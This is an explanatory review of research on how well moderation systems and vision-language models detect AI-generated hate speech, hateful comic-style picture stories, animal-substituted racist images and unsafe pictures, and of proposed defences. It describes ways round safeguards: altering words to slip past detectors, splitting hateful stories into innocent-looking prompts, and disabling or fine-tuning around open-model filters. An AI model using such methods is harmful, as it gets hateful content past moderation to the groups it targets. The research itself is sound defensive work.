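The best of eight detectors, an open model called TweetHate, had an F1 score of 0.864 on AI-written texts. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852 and Google's Perspective 0.821. Most detectors did better on these texts than on a comparison set of human posts, where Perspective scored 0.679.

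However, some detectors scored much lower on texts by OpenAI's GPT-4 than on texts by the earlier GPT-3.5. Perspective's score fell from 0.878 to 0.621, and that of OpenAI's own service fell from 0.905 to 0.658. False alarms explain much of the drop. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and the share of harmless texts that Perspective wrongly flagged rose from 18.5% to 53.7%. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle with newer language models and need constant updating. The evidence for a general trend is thin, since it comes from one pair of models and TweetHate's score barely fell, from 0.840 to 0.824.

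The researchers also tested whether someone could deliberately disguise hate speech. They took 120 hateful texts that three detectors had all caught and used published methods to alter individual words or letters automatically. One method got 96.6% of the texts past Perspective, so a detector that scores well on unaltered text can still fail when someone tries to evade it.

### Stories told across several pictures

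Some generators can now keep the same characters from one picture to the next, which makes comic strips easy to produce. A Nazi children's book from 1936 shows how a sequence of pictures can convey hate. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each scene is unremarkable alone, but together they imply that the lawyer cheated the couple.

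In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu, Qu and three others tested this with five commercial generators from Google and OpenAI. They selected 55 stories from 4,151 posts on 4chan and rewrote each so that every step described an ordinary scene. They tried each story on every generator in two languages and three visual styles, with three repetitions, for a total of 4,950 attempts. The generators completed 4,717 stories, and annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of these hateful, depending on the generator. Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 had the lowest rates, mainly because they garbled Chinese text that the story needed.

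Leng and colleagues tested the detectors on 969 hateful stories and 990 harmless ones. They wrote the harmless stories as close copies of the hateful ones, with similar people and settings but a different meaning, so a detector cannot succeed by reacting to the people or places shown. When they tested a system on both separate pictures and a single joined image, the table gives results for the format with the higher recall. The last four rows show the defences they proposed.

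| Method | Hateful stories caught | Harmless stories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| Q16 | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after extra training | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemini describes the story, then judges it | 80.2% | 0.3% |
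| Gemini checks the first image and all prompts | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini checks all prompts | 97.3% | 1.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general vision-language model, caught almost twice as many stories as Q16, the best of the dedicated safety models. Asking Gemini to describe the story before judging it helped further.

Checking the user's whole series of requests before generating each new picture worked best, and can stop a story before it is complete. Only the company running the generator can do this, because social media platforms normally receive just the finished pictures.

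The extra training used 400 picture stories, and some of their plots also appeared in the test. On new plots, the model caught 76.7% of hateful stories and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones, so it had learned more than the plots it was trained on.

### Animals in place of people

Propagandists have long drawn the people they hate as animals. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu and colleagues tested whether detectors still recognise a racist scene when a cat, rabbit, fox, pig or Labubu doll replaces the person. They sent 14,250 queries to image generators from six companies, and 88.3% produced a hateful image. GPT Image 2 produced the fewest hateful images, but still did so for 66.6% of text-only requests.

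These rates come from a narrow set of scenes. The researchers collected 792 images from 4chan and kept the 35 that two reviewers accepted as clearly hateful scenes. They also used 30 images from Wikimedia Commons that both reviewers considered hateful. The annotators saw the original version with people before labelling the animal version, and a viewer without the original might not recognise some of these images as hateful. Agreement on the labels was 96.0%, but nearly all the images were hateful, and Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.56.

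GPT-5.5, the best of five detectors, caught 73.9% of 4,370 hateful images. Gemini 3.1 Flash caught 67.7%, Q16 57.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5% and LlavaGuard 28.0%. Of the 4,370 images, 10.4% got past all five detectors.

The edited images show the effect of the substitution most directly, because they are based on the 30 Wikimedia images. GPT-5.5 caught all 30 originals but only 76.6% of the edited versions, and LlavaGuard's rate fell from 70% to 37.5%. OpenAI's and Amazon's commercial moderation services caught none of the originals, so the researchers left both services out of the main test.

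They then compared three defences on 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless images:

- **Better instructions.** Telling the model to imagine people in place of the animals raised Gemini's recall from 66.9% to 81.4%, but GPT-5.5's only from 76.1% to 79.3%.
- **Turning the animals back into people.** One model describes the picture, a second rewrites the description with human characters, and a third judges the result. This caught 92.7% of hateful images and wrongly flagged three harmless ones, or 0.08%. Without the rewriting step, it caught only 69.2%.
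- **Extra training.** A small vision-language model trained on such images caught 97.2%. Its F1 score of 0.979 implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the harmless images. It also caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu images, although the researchers had left that character out of its training.

The false-alarm rates were low partly because the harmless images were easy to identify. Most showed animals in pleasant or everyday scenes, whereas the harmless picture stories in the previous study closely resembled the hateful ones.

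### Labels, selection and false alarms

Detectors missed hidden shapes, picture stories and animal substitutes for different reasons, but in each case they did better once a defence made the meaning explicit. Blurring exposes a hidden shape, a written description connects the pictures in a story, and rewriting changes the animals back into the people they replaced. This is good evidence that the systems can often classify such content correctly once its meaning is clear.

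These studies do not measure how often such content escapes moderation in practice. The researchers chose or wrote the test material to be hateful in a particular way. The 55 picture stories, for example, are about 1% of the posts they came from. The researchers labelled the data for the first three benchmarks themselves, and in the 2026 studies small groups of annotators did the labelling after learning what to look for.

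Recall alone also hides false alarms, and the main tests of hidden messages and animal characters used only hateful images.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when hateful content is rare. If one in 1,000 sessions with an image generator produced a hateful story, the check on all prompts would catch almost every hateful session at the rates Leng and colleagues measured. It would also stop about 18 harmless sessions for each hateful one. The true number could be lower, because most users' stories look less like hateful ones than the test stories did. It could also be higher, because the measured rate comes from two false alarms among 110 harmless stories.

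## What does she propose should be done?

In 2023, Qu and her co-authors proposed that developers clean the training data, filter users' prompts, and check the generated images. Her other work includes methods for training vision-language models to recognise unsafe images and for tracing fake 3D objects to the model that made them.

### Data, prompts and finished images

Cleaning the training data changes the model itself, so it also helps with models that people download. The creators of LAION-400M, the dataset used to train Latent Diffusion, had already removed images that were not safe for work. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues still flagged some images in a sample from the dataset as unsafe. They call for stricter filtering but did not test how much it would reduce unsafe output.

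They tested a simple filter that discarded every prompt containing any of 66 keywords. The share of unsafe images fell only from 14.56% to 9.34%, even though they had used the same keywords to find some of the prompts, which should have favoured the filter. They do not report how many harmless prompts the filter blocked.

Qu and her co-authors recommend checking finished images with a classifier such as their own. However, theirs flagged only 19 of the 43 hateful memes (44.19%) that they had successfully generated. With so few memes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%. Only 35 of the 800 images they labelled for training and testing the classifier were hateful. They suggest adding hateful memes to the training data.

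### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can refuse prompts, but someone who downloads a model and runs it themselves can delete the filter or never install one. Qu and colleagues therefore describe prompt filtering as "not applicable" to open models such as Stable Diffusion.

A check on finished images has the same weakness if it runs on the user's computer. Stable Diffusion comes with one, which compares each image with a list of sensitive concepts, such as nudity, and shows a black picture if the match is too close. A user can switch it off, as the researchers did.

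Clean training data is harder to get around, but a user can still teach a downloaded model new subjects. DreamBooth, the most successful of the three editing methods in the study, took about 15 minutes on a powerful machine to teach Stable Diffusion a hateful meme from a few pictures. The authors want editing methods that cannot learn hateful symbols, but they do not explain how to build them.

Social media platforms can still check uploaded images, whichever model made them. Qu and her co-authors also want tools that detect whether an image is AI-generated, to help moderators spot organised hate campaigns.

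### Freedom, safety and the meaning of "unsafe"

Qu has said little in public about regulation. Her clearest statement is in Koltermann's *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images*, an interview that CISPA published on 10 November 2023. She said there "needs to be a trade-off between freedom and security of content", but that strict regulation makes sense to stop unsafe images from circulating widely on mainstream platforms. She did not say who should regulate, or whether she wanted new laws. Elsewhere in the interview she used "regulate" to mean removing unsafe keywords from prompts, so she may have meant rules set by companies.

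Her other known statements for a general audience also date from 2023. In July she summarised the research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (Qu, 2023). On 14 November the technology news site TNW reported the three remedies in *'Unsafe' AI images proliferate online* (2023). On her homepage, last updated in June 2026, Qu writes that she develops defences against the spread of harmful content on social media. She takes no position on regulation there.

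The case for focusing on mainstream platforms is that an image can do far more damage once it spreads. *UnsafeBench* gives the example of sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift, which spread widely in January 2024. Rules about circulation can also work for images made with models that lack safeguards.

One objection to filters is that they also remove legitimate art. Qu and colleagues say it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. When labeling images, they judged content and intention regardless of style, and counted some painted nudity as unsafe. A filter trained on such labels could block art that many people consider acceptable.

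Political speech raises a similar problem. Qu's 2023 and 2024 studies counted political images as unsafe, but *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) left them out because people may consider them unsafe only in certain cultures.

Critics can also object that "unsafe" has no agreed definition. Qu acknowledged this in the 2023 interview, and in *Unsafe Diffusion* she and her co-authors urged researchers and AI developers to agree on one. Her later tool, PerspectiveVision, uses adjustable categories instead of a fixed definition, but someone still has to decide what to ban.

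A picture can also be acceptable in one context and harmful in another. In *Bridging the Gap*, Qu and colleagues tested three models with a legitimate use for each unsafe concept, such as showing a Confederate flag in a documentary about extremist movements. The models accepted the pictures only 26% to 40% of the time. One of them, LLaVA-7B, flagged 37% of the pictures when the prompts were general questions about safety, but rejected 74% when the prompts described a legitimate use. Words such as "extremist" in the descriptions may have led to more rejections. This supports the worry about legitimate speech, because explaining a picture's purpose did not reliably prevent its rejection.

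### Training models to recognise unsafe pictures

*Bridging the Gap* is mainly about the opposite error, in which a model accepts a harmful picture. Qu and colleagues compiled 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as sexual harassment and self-harm. They showed each image to eight vision-language models and asked five questions, including whether it was safe to view on social media. They then asked the same questions with a blank image and the concept described in words.

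The models judged 81% to 95% of the concepts unsafe when given them as text, but only 14% to 70% of the pictures. Failure to recognize what the pictures showed does not fully explain this gap. When the researchers asked what a picture showed and offered four answers, five of the eight models chose correctly at least 90% of the time. That score excludes refusals and unclear answers, which made up a third of all responses. The four options also named the concept, so a model could pass this test and still miss the harm when nobody pointed it out. Shown a picture of cyberbullying with the words "You Loser", LLaVA-7B described the person and the laptop but not the insult.

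To reduce the gap, the researchers trained LLaVA-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score. They used 80% of their unsafe images and an equal number of ordinary pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model answers safety questions about a batch of pictures.
2. A small language model reads each answer and works out whether it means "safe" or "unsafe". The answer earns a higher reward if this matches the picture's label, plus a bonus for length. Without the bonus, the model could score well by replying only "No" to every unsafe picture.
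3. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In simplified form, the training maximises:

reward + λ × variety of answers − β × distance from the original model

The variety term encourages the model to try different answers, and the distance term discourages large changes that could damage its other abilities. The weights λ and β control how much each term matters.

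The researchers compared PPO with two common methods that learn from example answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy correct answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a good answer to a bad one. They tested each version on 690 images, half of them unsafe:

| Version of LLaVA-7B | Unsafe images recognised | Safe images accepted | Informativeness (1 to 5) | General ability (0 to 1) |
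|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 96.2% | 4.3 | 0.708 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.4% | 98.0% | 2.0 | 0.558 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 0.656 |
| PPO | 88.4% | 92.2% | 4.7 | 0.687 |

PPO gave the best balance, as the model recognised far more unsafe images, explained its answers well and lost little general ability. Supervised fine-tuning was more accurate on these images but produced short, repetitive answers. Part of that difference arose because the researchers wrote the example answers for both rival methods from a fixed template, and better examples might have narrowed the gap.

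However, the model also wrongly rejected more safe images, 7.8% compared with 3.8% before. These images showed ordinary things, so the test does not show how the model would treat a history lesson or a political cartoon. The gain was also smaller on SMID, an outside collection of morally positive and negative images, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.8%.

### Tracing fake 3D objects

Another approach is to determine where content came from, which avoids having to define "unsafe". Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to point clouds of 3D objects in *FakePCD*. They worry that a contractor could sell generated objects as real scans, or that an attacker could replace a design before it goes to a 3D printer. An attacker could also feed a fake aircraft to a surveillance drone's laser sensors.

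Their system first learns from labelled examples to identify each object's source. It then trains on shifted, rotated and slightly distorted copies, learning to place objects from the same source close together and those from different sources far apart. To find the source of a new object, it measures the object's average distance to 100 reference objects from each known source. It picks the nearest source, or labels the object "unknown" if every source is too far away.

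The researchers built a collection of 99,280 point clouds from five generators and ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models that served as the real objects. They treated three of the generators and ShapeNet as known sources and kept the other two generators out of training. The results for aeroplanes, cars and chairs were strong:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known sources only | 100% |
| Known sources, when "unknown" is also a possible answer | 82% to 96% |
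| Recognising the two unfamiliar generators as unknown | 73% to 100% |

An ordinary classifier did not identify any of the objects from the unfamiliar generators as unknown. Qu and colleagues also mapped the points that most influenced their system and found a distinct pattern for each source. For real aeroplanes, the nose, wing tips and tail mattered most.

The system was less reliable with kinds of object it had not trained on. For benches, cabinets and lamps, it identified known sources 58% to 84% of the time but failed to recognise unknown ones. Moving an object far from its original position also lowered accuracy. The researchers used samples from the unfamiliar generators to help choose the distance limit, and a real investigator might not have such samples. When they tried two more generators, the F1 score was still between 0.71 and 0.90. However, ShapeNet objects are computer models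 and lack the noise and gaps of laser scans, so the results may not apply to the contractor or drone examples.

### Handling harmful material

Research on harmful images can help abusers and harm the people who label the images. In the three image studies discussed here, Qu and her co-authors kept the labelling within their research team. For *Bridging the Gap*, they also limited exposure, scheduled breaks and held regular mental health check-ins. CISPA's ethics board approved that study and *UnsafeBench*, on the understanding that labellers would not see illegal images, such as child sexual abuse material.

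Labelling within the team protects outsiders but lets a small group decide what counts as unsafe. Shen and Wu, who co-wrote *UnsafeBench*, also labelled images for *Bridging the Gap*. To reduce bias in the later study, Qu and colleagues asked labellers whether a picture showed a named concept, rather than whether it was safe. Agreement was higher than in *UnsafeBench* (Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.47).

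The researchers share both image collections only on request and for research. They fear that someone could use the images from *Bridging the Gap* to train a model to produce harmful content. They also warn that someone could swap the "safe" and "unsafe" labels and use the researchers' training method to train a model on the wrong standards.

For *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues withheld the 66 keywords and the 30 phrases they had written to provoke unsafe images, but offered both to researchers on request. This is only a modest obstacle, because the paper includes the fixed sentence, examples of completed prompts and the sources of the keywords. They acknowledge that explaining how to generate hateful memes could help abusers, but argue that raising awareness matters more, because developers and researchers need to understand the problem to build safeguards. Their case is stronger because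 the editing methods were already public, but they did not measure how much their instructions would help an abuser.
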